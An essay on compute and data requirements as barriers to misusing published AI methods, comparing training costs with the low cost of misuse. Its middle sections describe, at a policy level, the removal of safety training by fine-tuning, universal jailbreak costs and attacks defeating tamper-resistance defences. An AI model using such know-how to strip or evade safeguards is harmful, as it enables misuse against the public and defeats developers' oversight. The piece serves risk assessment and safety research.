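# Who can use published AI methods: compute and data requirements as a barrier to misuse

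## What does it take to use a published AI method?

Researchers in artificial intelligence publish much of what they find, and anyone who reads a published method may try to use it, including people planning fraud, surveillance or an attack on a computer network. Often they can't, because many AI methods require large numbers of specialised chips and large quantities of text. A *resource barrier* is the compute or data that an actor must have before a published method is useful to them. *Compute* means the computing work that goes into training or running a model, measured in operations, hardware or money. Resource barriers vary widely between publications.

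The resources needed to use a published AI method vary widely. A *jailbreak*, a prompt that makes a model answer requests its developer trained it to refuse, can be a few sentences long, and a reader only has to paste it into a chat window. This may well be free, since most popular models come with some free use (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). By contrast, a reader needs a data centre to follow the training recipe in the technical report on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on April 23, 2026 (NVIDIA, *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, 2026). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (also called weights), the adjustable numbers that training sets, and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

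*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND Corporation study of how AI know-how leaks, draws the same contrast. A training recipe is useful only to an actor with the compute, data and engineers to carry it out, while prompting and fine-tuning techniques take few enough resources that a small team, or even one person, can use them to get more out of a public model. The study is about stolen recipes, and it adds that a thief who cannot use one might still sell it to someone who can. If the recipe is published, that person gets it for free.

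### The parts of a publication

"Publication" covers several different things. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that AI researchers can choose how much to release, from basic insights through detailed results, code, datasets and trained networks up to easy-to-use tools. The list below adds prompts.

| Part | What it gives the reader | What the reader still has to supply |
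|---|---|---|
| Idea | A principle, and some evidence that it works | The details, the code, the data, the compute, and the experiments to get it working |
| Detailed recipe | Sizes, settings and the order of the steps | Code, data, and compute for the full run |
| Code | A working program | Data and compute |
| Dataset | Text or examples to train on | A method, storage and compute |
| Weights | A finished model | Hardware to run it, rented or owned |
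| Prompt | The exact words | Access to a model on which they work |
| Ready-made tool | A program with an interface | Often only a computer or an account |

Most releases include some of these parts and leave out others. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies one of the more complete releases, which includes the weights, training configurations, data mixtures and code of a 16-billion-parameter model. V4-Pro is an *open-weight model*, meaning anyone can download its weights, but its report is vague about the 33 trillion tokens used to train it and names no datasets, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. Someone repeating the training run would have to find their own text.

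A published component can also be incomplete in itself. Code that depends on a company's internal software libraries is largely unusable outside that company, and Solaiman and colleagues use cases like this to distinguish *release* (a component is available) from *access* (someone can in practice do something with it). Weights leave the user less work than any other component that carries a model's full abilities. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, stress that anyone who has the weights can get round the developer's safeguards and, with enough expertise and compute, train the model further without oversight. The developer also cannot take the weights back after releasing them.

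### Training, fine-tuning and running

An actor can train, fine-tune or run a model, and these require very different amounts of computing power. *Training* builds the model: it predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and the training program adjusts its parameters after each batch to reduce its errors. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a small dataset to change the model's behaviour. *Running* the model (inference) means feeding it an input and collecting the output, without changing its parameters. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes training as the most compute-intensive part of development and later enhancements as typically far less compute-intensive.

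A short formula gives the size of a training run. The unit is the *FLOP*, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.**

The 6 FLOP that training takes per parameter per token come from matrix multiplication, as JAX's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* explains. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass adds 4 FLOP because it takes two more matrix multiplications of the same size, one to find how each parameter should change and one to carry the error back to the previous layer. Running a model needs only the forward pass, so it takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

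A small case shows the formula at work. In October 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy published *nanochat*, a complete set of code for building a miniature chatbot. Sam Dobson trained a copy, and Hugging Face's *nanochat* page records the details: about 561 million parameters, 11.2 billion tokens of public web text, eight H100 chips (Nvidia's data-centre processors) and roughly three hours. The formula gives

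6 × 561 million × 11.2 billion ≈ 3.8 × 10^19 FLOP,

which agrees with the 4 × 10^19 on the page. Willison (2025) puts the rent for such a machine at about $24 an hour, so the whole job, including some later stages, comes to around $100. What you get for $100 is not much of a model. It scored 24% on MMLU, a test with four options per question, which is what guessing would earn.

V4-Pro is a *mixture-of-experts* model, meaning that each token passes through only some of its parameters (49 billion of 1.6 trillion). *Estimation*, the guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of AI models, counts only the active parameters for such models. That gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 FLOP, some 250,000 times the nanochat run.

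The same formula applies to fine-tuning, which uses far fewer tokens. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on one pass through a million tokens takes about 5 × 10^16 FLOP, several hundred times less than training nanochat. The price of removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning also depends on this compute.

### Operations, hardware, money and data

EleutherAI's *Transformer Math* relates the count of operations to hardware: the number of chips, times the speed each one achieves in practice, times the duration of the run, equals the same 6 × parameters × tokens. At nanochat's pace, its eight chips would need about 88 years to perform V4-Pro's operations, while roughly 2,900 chips would need three months. Even the 88-year figure is generous, because a model of that size would not fit in eight chips' memory. An actor who could pay for the operations might still lack the hardware to run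 them, so capacity is a separate barrier from cost.

The speed each chip achieves also varies. Epoch AI finds that large training runs typically reach 30 to 50% of their chips' rated speed, and for that reason prefers counting operations to estimating them from chip time. *LinMix* (2026), a research project on choosing the mixture of text for training, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 32 billion tokens. The formula gives about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP for each, but one took 233 chip-hours and the other 272. Even the faster run, on code without special optimisation, performed operations at about half nanochat's rate per chip.

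The cost also depends on whether an actor buys chips, rents them, or pays someone else by the token. At nanochat's rental price of about $3 per chip-hour, V4-Pro's main run would cost somewhat under $20 million. That excludes failed runs, experiments, later training stages and salaries, which can cost far more than the main run. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of compute for the final run of an earlier model, V3, while outside analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

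Running a large model takes few operations per reply but a lot of memory, since every parameter must be loaded whether or not it is active. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, fills 405 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and needs at least eight H100s, which cost about $200,000. At two bytes per parameter, with room for the longest inputs, it needs twelve. Hosting V3 took eight newer chips, which cost at least $256,000, not including servers. Full fine-tuning of the Llama model takes 3.25 terabytes, the memory of about forty H100s, so fine-tuning is cheap only for smaller models or with techniques that train a small set of added parameters and leave the rest fixed.

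Someone who only wants answers from a model can pay far less. The Decoder lists V4-Pro at $3.48 per million output tokens, so a million replies of 500 tokens each would cost about $1,740. A single training run takes far more compute than a single reply, but running models can still take up most of the world's AI compute because the total grows with use. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that running models made up 90% of the AI workload there.

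Using a published method also takes data, which more chips cannot replace. Nanochat is easy to reproduce partly because its training text is public. Storage is rarely the obstacle. The Pile, a well-known training dataset, takes up about 1.3 terabytes, which Solaiman and colleagues consider relatively accessible. Finding out what text a model was trained on, and obtaining it, can be much harder.

### Who gains from a publication

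Shevlane and Dafoe built their framework in the aftermath of a dispute over GPT-2, a text generator whose larger versions OpenAI at first held back in 2019 for fear of mass-produced fake text. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and released their copy, to show that a malicious actor could do the same and that holding it back was futile. (Twelve hours on nanochat's rented machine, under $300, now gives something slightly better than GPT-2, by Willison's account.)

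The students' argument concerns what the framework calls *counterfactual possession*, which is an actor's having the knowledge even if the work had not been published. Publication changes little if attackers would have had the knowledge anyway. They could discover it independently, get it from one another, or learn it from another research group that publishes the same thing soon after. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the last possibility as an excuse for publishing, since every group could reason that way. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to take.

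*Absorption and application capacity* is an attacker's ability to understand the research and put it to use. It depends partly on *sufficiency*, which ranges from publications that contain everything the harmful act requires to publications that take a large investment in resources and complementary knowledge to use. The jailbreak is near the first end of that range, and the V4-Pro report is near the second.

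Compute limits both who can apply a published method and who could have discovered it, because finding a method takes experiments. The whole *LinMix* project used about 51,000 chip-hours, including failed jobs. Someone applying the finished method would use 700 to 2,700 chip-hours to train one batch of small trial models, then 233 or 272 to train the model they wanted at the billion-parameter size. Discovering the method therefore took roughly 17 to 55 times as much compute as applying it would.

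The actors who gain most from a publication can apply its result but could not have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the *Goldilocks zone*. In the "Einstein case", only a handful of the world's best scientists could have produced the knowledge, so the zone extends up to very capable actors. In the "script kiddie" case (hackers' slang for someone who runs other people's attack programs), applying the knowledge takes almost no ability, so the zone extends down to nearly everyone.

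On their account, each part of a publication helps a different group of actors most. A strong insight matters most to highly capable actors who had almost found it themselves. Code matters most to less capable actors, since a strong team could rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to actors who can't afford to train the model, and the more compute the training took, the larger that group is. A single release can therefore help a rival laboratory with its insight and a small criminal group with its weights.

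The framework seems right to me as far as it goes, but it ranks actors on a single scale of capability, and the actors with the most compute are not always the most talented. A brilliant doctoral student may have no chips, while a rich organisation may have thousands of chips but nobody with a new idea. A resource barrier raises the floor of the zone, which is the minimum capability needed to use the method. If the floor rises past the ceiling, the zone closes, because everyone with the means to use the method would have found it anyway. How often that happens depends on whether the organisations with the chips also have the ideas, which they do not in the Einstein case.

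Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders. Defenders are often large technology companies whose own researchers would probably have reached the insight unaided, so they may learn less from a publication than a small attacker does. Shevlane and Dafoe also warn against judging a release by the most capable attacker alone. A state may well be able to do the research itself, but many other attackers have far less talent and compute.

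### Four groups of actors

It helps to sort wrongdoers, and everyone else, by how much they could spend on one project. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five attackers: a lone amateur with $1,000, a lone professional with $10,000, a ten-person criminal group with $1 million, a hundred-person state operation with $10 million, and a thousand people with $1 billion. Those budgets are for stealing secrets, so they are only a rough guide to spending on compute. The table uses the round numbers for four groups and converts them into operations at nanochat's price and speed.

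| Group | Rough budget for one project | Training compute it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| An individual | Up to $10,000 | 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 140 nanochat runs |
| A small organised group | Up to $1 million | 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of V4-Pro's main run |
| A well-funded company or university | Up to $10 million | 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about half of that run |
| A state or large laboratory | From $10 million to $1 billion or more | At the top, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about fifty such runs |

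The boundaries are approximate, since many companies could raise $20 million and many states could not assemble the chips. Groups also spend well below their limits. The whole *LinMix* project, for example, would have cost about $150,000 at $3 per chip-hour. Money does not always guarantee access to hardware, either. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations since October 2022, and Sastry and colleagues observe that such controls are feasible because chips are physical objects that a seller can withhold, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Using a method also takes skill, which sometimes excludes more readers than cost does, but compute and data are treated separately here because they can be counted and compared across methods.

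## What can one person do with a published method and a few hundred dollars?

A few hundred dollars will not train a useful model, as nanochat shows, but it goes much further on a model that somebody else has trained. A person who wants harmful answers from such a model rarely has to teach it anything, because it learned chemistry and programming in the original training run, which the developer paid for. The developer then trained it to refuse certain requests, and the attacker only needs to change those refusals. *Safeguard removal* means altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses.

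### Why altering a model costs so little

Take a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula for training compute gives

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP.

The original run took 15 million times the 5 × 10^16 FLOP of one fine-tuning pass over a million tokens, entirely because it processed more tokens. Each H100 (a *GPU*, the type of chip that does most AI computing) in nanochat's machine performed about 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP an hour. At that speed, a single H100 would need roughly 50 years for the original run and just under two minutes for the fine-tuning. At $3 an hour, the original run would cost about $1.4 million and the fine-tuning about nine cents.

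A million training tokens is a fair allowance. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, needed only 340 examples, totaling 87,743 tokens (RLHF is training on human ratings, a common way of teaching a model to refuse). The prices they give imply three passes over the data, or about 263,000 tokens. Other attacks have used several thousand examples, which would come to a million tokens or more if each example were the same length. The exact figure hardly matters, because even a hundred million tokens would take one H100 only about three hours and cost about $9.

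Memory is a tighter limit than operations. The usual solution is *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish combined LoRA with a compressed copy of the frozen weights in *LoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). By their figures, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, or at least 35 gigabytes at half a byte. Either amount fits on one data-centre GPU.

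### What removal cost in 2023 and 2024

Lermen and colleagues worked on Llama 2-Chat, then Meta's newest open-weight chatbot. Zhan and colleagues attacked GPT-4, whose weights are not public, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. A year later, in *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) repeated the exercise on Llama 3 with faster software.

| Experiment | Model | What it took | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
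| Lermen and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2-Chat, 7 to 70 billion parameters | One GPU and under $200, including the data | The largest model refused 5 of 520 harmful requests |
| Zhan and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4 | 340 examples and under $245, including the data; no hardware | Harmful answers to 95% of 59 test requests, up from 7% |
| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | One GPU for 5 minutes, under $0.50 | About as many harmful answers as the best jailbreaks get |
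| Volkov, 2024 | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | One GPU for 45 minutes, under $2.50 | The same |

Newer fine-tuning methods cut Volkov's times by a further factor of three to five, and a free online notebook service was enough to alter the smaller model in half an hour. He estimates that the job took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023. The models kept their abilities in all three experiments, as far as standard tests can show. The altered 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 63% on MMLU, compared with 62% before.

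Zhan and colleagues put their total cost at roughly $243, and more of it went to labor than to computing. Paying people $17 an hour to write harmful requests cost $135, and fine-tuning cost $63. They could have spent less, because most of their requests came from a set that other researchers had already published. The $63 is an estimate, since OpenAI did not yet sell GPT-4 fine-tuning to the public and the team had to guess the price from that of a cheaper model.

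*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recalls a still cheaper case from the same period, in which ten examples and less than $0.20 weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, again through OpenAI's own service. The paper uses this case to argue that restricting open weights is misguided, because any company that sells fine-tuning exposes its models to the same attack. Such a company can still improve its defenses, though, which nobody can do for a model that people have already downloaded. After Zhan and colleagues reported their result, OpenAI began to filter harmful inputs, and although their training examples still got through when they published, the company could keep tightening the filter.

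Lermen and colleagues tried to limit the damage by withholding their altered weights, their dataset and the exact method. This probably didn't hold anyone back for long. Volkov notes that a good altered version of the largest Llama 3 was publicly available within 20 days. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards. The added parameters that LoRA produces fit in a file of under 100 megabytes, which anyone can attach to their own copy of the model. So only the first person has to pay the low price of removing a model's safeguards, and others can download the result.

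### What the attacker gets

If safeguard removal only unlocks what a model already knows, an altered model should answer many more harmful requests without knowing any more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* on two families of open-weight models, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then measured how often the model complied with questions about biological, chemical and computer attacks and, separately, how many multiple-choice questions it got right on a test of the knowledge behind such attacks.

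Compliance started under 5% for most of the Llama models and rose to as much as 95%. Their knowledge stayed about the same. With or without safeguards, the smallest model (one billion parameters) answered around 55% of the biology questions correctly, and the largest answered about 85%.

The researchers estimate a model's *effective dangerous capability* by multiplying the share of answers it knows by the share of requests it complies with. They call the difference in this score between the altered and unaltered model the *safety gap*. A model that knows 85% of the answers scores about 0.04 if it complies with 5% of requests and about 0.81 if it complies with 95%. Nearly all the Llama models scored below 0.05 with their safeguards on, whatever their size, but the score rose with size once the safeguards were off. A developer who tests only the finished product therefore sees almost no difference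 between a small model and a huge one.

As models get larger, the attacker's costs rise much more slowly in absolute terms than the developer's. Fine-tuning the 405-billion-parameter Llama on a million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP, or about an hour and a half of one H100's time. Memory is again the difficulty. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight H100s and still had to write separate code for a compressed copy, because their toolkit could not fit the full model. A machine with eight H100s rents for about $24 an hour. An attacker who chooses a larger model therefore benefits from more of the developer's spending, at a price one person can still afford.

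Zhan and colleagues' experiment supports the same reading. They trained GPT-4 on answers written by a weaker model, an uncensored Llama 2. If the examples had passed on knowledge, GPT-4 would have moved towards the weaker model's level, but its MMLU score fell only from 82% to 81%.

The knowledge test uses harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues accept that it would overstate the danger if models do worse on the dangerous ones. Fine-tuning also harmed the models somewhat, lowering their scores on easy trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points. Larger models lost less, and another removal method that involves no training left quality almost unchanged.

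The more important objection is that an unlocked model can only help with what it is capable of doing. OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned its own open-weight gpt-oss models and reported that they still did not reach its thresholds for high capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this result but calls the real-world effect of such safeguards uncertain. Being able to unlock a model for a dollar matters little if the model cannot help with a serious attack, and if it can, the price will not protect anyone. The argument over open weights therefore depends mostly on how capable the models are, and hardly at all on the price of unlocking them.

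### Attempts to raise the price

Developers could change this if they found safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for improving *tamper resistance*, meaning how much fine-tuning a safeguard survives.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defences built in. For each pair of model and attack, the team tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. They graded harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer complied and how specific and convincing it was. Every model's most harmful result was above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In a smaller trial with 64 harmful examples,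 a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93.

Limiting how much ability the model can lose makes the test more realistic than counting refusals. When the team dropped this limit and looked only for harmful answers, one 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%. A careless attacker can easily end up with a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. This gives little protection, though, because trying again is cheap. Forty runs of a million tokens each on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 75 minutes on an H100 and cost under $4, excluding grading.

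Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven published defences and applied them to three models. On the two models already trained to follow instructions, four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended figure. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, and tampering still brought harmfulness to 0.70 or more. The seventh, *TAR*, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during training, lowered harmfulness after tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two.

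The defences did better against a weak attack, with at most 64 steps of fine-tuning and only 2% harmful data. After some adjustment, a defence called *Booster* cut the harmfulness of one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals, so a defence like this may stop a business from unlocking its model by accident, but it won't stop anyone who does it deliberately.

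Training a model until its defences fail costs little. Casper and colleagues observe that the inventors of defences often report that their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps, where a *step* is one update of the weights after a small batch of examples. Outside testers have found that the best survive only several hundred. If a batch holds eight examples of 260 tokens, ten thousand steps on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 10^18 FLOP, which is less than 40 minutes on one H100 and costs about $2. For a 70-billion-parameter model it would cost about $17. Casper and colleagues reach a similar figure, tens of dollars at most, and doubt whether resistance to thousands of steps would be a meaningful obstacle.

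By the same arithmetic, a safeguard on the smaller model would have to withstand about 50 million steps to use up the $10,000 that an individual might spend, around a hundred thousand times as many as the best defences have withstood in outside tests. Even if tamper resistance improves a great deal, one determined person may still be able to afford to remove the safeguard.

Attackers can also get round the defence without fine-tuning the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used two known attacks of this kind against TAR and a newer defence, *SEAM*, which makes a model lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. On one standard set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 2% to 73% for an 8-billion-parameter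 Llama protected by SEAM, and from 5% to 26% for one protected by TAR.

These rates somewhat overstate how well the attack works, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked on it. But ten variants, chosen on a separate set of requests, recovered about 85% of the full result on average. TAR resisted the attack best, but it made the model less capable. The public version of a TAR-protected Llama that Hossain and colleagues tested scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the ordinary model.

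Methods that try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge have fared no better. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken the best of them, which suggests that they hide the knowledge without removing it. If developers instead filter dangerous text out of the original training data, an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove the model's safeguards.

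The evidence on open weights comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Staff of FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, wrote *The Safety Gap Toolkit* and co-wrote *TamperBench*, and people from Palisade Research worked on both the Llama 2 and the Llama 3 experiments. But the British government's testers at the UK AI Security Institute agree with them. Their *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes trained-in refusals on open-weight models as cheap to remove with basic techniques.

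### Jailbreaks and the price of an expert's time

A jailbreak needs no GPU and no training data, and it is the only one of these attacks that works on a closed model whose owner offers no fine-tuning. The main requirement is the time it takes to find a prompt that works, which has increased for some systems.

The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse, one of the areas companies defend most heavily. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public weakness in the earlier system, while breaking the later one took more than 7 hours and a new attack. Both attacks were *universal jailbreaks*, which work across many harmful requests, and the Institute has found one for every system it has tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards.

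Seven hours of an expert's time does not cost much, but the Institute expects that a novice would need far longer. Skill is therefore a more serious barrier than compute for the best-defended systems.

Protection also varies widely by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by one of the Institute's researchers, gives the time to break a model's safeguards as 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. It also puts open-weight models at about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A person who wants help with fraud therefore meets much weaker defences than one who wants help with a pathogen, even on the same model. The Institute found almost no link between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. Resistance seems to depend on how much work the company puts into its safeguards.

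FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, turned the difficulty into dollars. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, wrote a program that recombines them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models under identical conditions. They defined a universal jailbreak as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area, and estimated what an attacker with the same program would spend to find one. The figures date from July 2026:

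| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the subjects tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; more than $14,000 if one exists |

One person with a few hundred dollars could therefore have afforded two of the four, while the other two would cost more than $10,000, the limit assumed here for an individual. A well-defended closed model can impose a resource barrier large enough to matter to one person, unlike a safeguard on open weights.

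The $14,000 figure applies to only one kind of attack, a program that shuffles known techniques, and FAR.AI deliberately left some attacks out. An experienced attacker who learns from each failure would do better. For some models, such expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. FAR.AI failed to break the two strongest models, while the Institute succeeded against everything it tested. These results are compatible because the Institute's experts were free to invent new attacks.

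Some of the jailbreak building blocks that worked for FAR.AI came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about fifteen minutes. A published jailbreak saves the next attacker the whole search, but the company can also read it and patch the weakness. Published methods for removing safeguards by altering a model's weights keep working on every copy people have already downloaded, for as long as the model is worth using.

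Attackers can also choose their target. Someone refused by the best-defended model can try another, or download an open-weight model and switch off its refusals. The defenses on the strongest closed models therefore limit access only to abilities that no less-defended model has. They don't keep anyone from getting a phishing email, which almost any model can write, but they may matter a good deal for help that only the two or three most capable models can give.

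### What the harm itself costs to run

An attacker who has a compliant model still has to run it, but this is also cheap for most kinds of fraud and propaganda. A million social media posts of 50 tokens each come to 50 million tokens. On a model with 30 billion parameters, at 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that takes 3 × 10^18 FLOP, or about two hours on one H100 at nanochat's speed. Generating text is usually slower than this because the chip spends much of its time moving weights in and out of memory. The attacker could instead buy the tokens from V4-Pro for about $174 at its listed price, if the company hosting the model did not object.

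For *Small models, big threats*, a RAND Corporation position paper, Puri (2026) first collected the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six standard tests and looked at how large a model had to be to reach a given average score. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. An average of 35% was a respectable score, since the best model averaged only 52%. Puri accepts that test scores can mislead, since many people suspect that developers tune models to the tests.

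He then estimated the compute used in real campaigns, including an automated disinformation campaign around the Brexit referendum and an email scam that cost a company millions of dollars. He divided each campaign into units of work, such as a post, an image or a stretch of cloned speech, and measured how much compute each unit required on a V100, an Nvidia data-centre chip several generations old. Because nobody knows the exact length of the posts or the resolution of the images, he repeated the calculation many times with different assumptions and used the range of results.

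For most campaigns, the estimated range of compute fell largely within what a single V100, or the processor in a high-end Apple desktop, could handle. Ten V100s exceeded the upper estimate for every campaign, and Puri found that they would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. That is more than a few hundred dollars, but most campaigns would probably need fewer chips, and an attacker could rent them. Several ordinary uses, including protein-structure prediction and training recommendation systems, needed more compute than any of the campaigns, so a compute limit low enough to stop the campaigns would stop those uses too.

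Puri's main caveat is that all the simulations assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and nobody has fully shown that models this small can carry out the campaigns. He thinks they soon will be able to, if they can't already. In one experiment he cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In others, people could pick out fake faces and voices made by very small models only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. His evidence is weaker for targeted phishing. The best of it comes from Claude 3.5, a much stronger closed model, and he infers that small open models can match it because they rank higher on a popular leaderboard.

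The simulations also cover only the generation of content. A scammer still needs accounts that platforms don't close, a list of targets and a way to collect the money, and cheaper text helps with none of them. Compute is cheap enough that it won't stop the scammer, but the scam could still fail for lack of any of these.

Low cost has plainly mattered for at least one kind of harm, the making of fake sexual images. The original DeepNude app, which produced fake nude pictures of real women, was a variant of a lightweight image model, and Puri notes that copies of it still circulate. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people making these images needed neither a large model nor much hardware, and one usable picture is enough to do harm.

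### Where running cost does limit an attacker

Running cost starts to matter when a model has to work for a long time on each target and often fails. Searching software for exploitable flaws is the clearest case. An *agent* (a model that takes actions with tools, reads the results and decides what to do next) can use millions of tokens on a single attempt, and each new target needs attempts of its own. What the attacker pays for a result is

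**cost per success = (tokens per attempt × price per token) ÷ success rate.**

The UK AI Security Institute allowed its agents up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on a set of cyber tasks. At V4-Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, a full-length attempt would cost just under $9, and if one in four succeeded, each success would cost about $35. With a model ten times as expensive, each success would cost about $350, so a person with $300 could expect roughly one. These figures are only illustrative, since the Institute tested a different model and input tokens also cost money, usually at a lower rate. Still, a small budget for agents reduces the number of successes a person can expect, whereas too small a budget for a training run leaves them with no model at all.

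A better method can lower this barrier a good deal without any change to the model. A *scaffold* is the program around an agent that gives it tools and instructions. After two weeks of concentrated work, the Institute's staff had developed one that reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens a non-optimised scaffold needed. In the example above, this would cut the cost of a success from $35 to about $4.50, or from $350 to about $45. If a team published such a scaffold, a person with $300 could attempt nearly eight times as many targets, while a state that had already built its own would gain little.

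The success rate matters even more than the price, because no amount of money buys a success from a model that cannot do the task. In late 2025 the Institute reported that models could increasingly take the first of nine steps in one of its *cyber ranges*, which are practice networks for simulated attacks, but seldom the second or third. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that a year later OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range the Institute had built. Both models are closed, so to use them an attacker has to get past OpenAI's safeguards as well as pay for the tokens.

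Once a model can do the work, an attacker's budget limits how many attempts they can make. A group with $1 million can make more than 3,000 times as many attempts as a person with $300, and can run them all at once. The best hope for the person with $300 is a single flaw in widely used software, because one success can then be reused against many victims.

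## Does a frontier training recipe help anyone without a frontier budget?

Removing a model's safeguards is cheap because the developer has already paid for the training. Someone following a published training recipe has to do the training themselves. The most expensive recipes are *frontier-scale*, meaning they need as much compute as it takes to train the most capable models of the day. Hardly anyone could carry one out in full, but some of its ideas may still help in a smaller training run.

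### What a frontier run costs

Laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have had to estimate it. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks outsiders have generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), adds that many of the models used "considerably less" and that the figure includes the later stages of training.

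At nanochat's speed and rental price, one successful training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 62 million chip-hours on H100s and cost about $190 million. Finishing it in three months would take about 29,000 chips.

Only a state or a large laboratory could afford a frontier training run. A company with $10 million could buy about 5% of one, a group with $1 million about 0.5%, and a person with $10,000 about 0.005%.

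Among the largest organisations, though, the hardware is fairly widespread. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had the equivalent of fewer than 4 million H100s at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Google, Meta and many other owners hold the rest. At nanochat's speed, 4 million H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about sixteen hours, so a model's final training run is a small part of these companies' chip use.

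McCandlish said "most", which allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, suspects that Anthropic's largest models used more. As an outsider, he guesses that 3 × 10^26 FLOP is possible for Claude Fable 5, which would cost more than $500 million at the same price.

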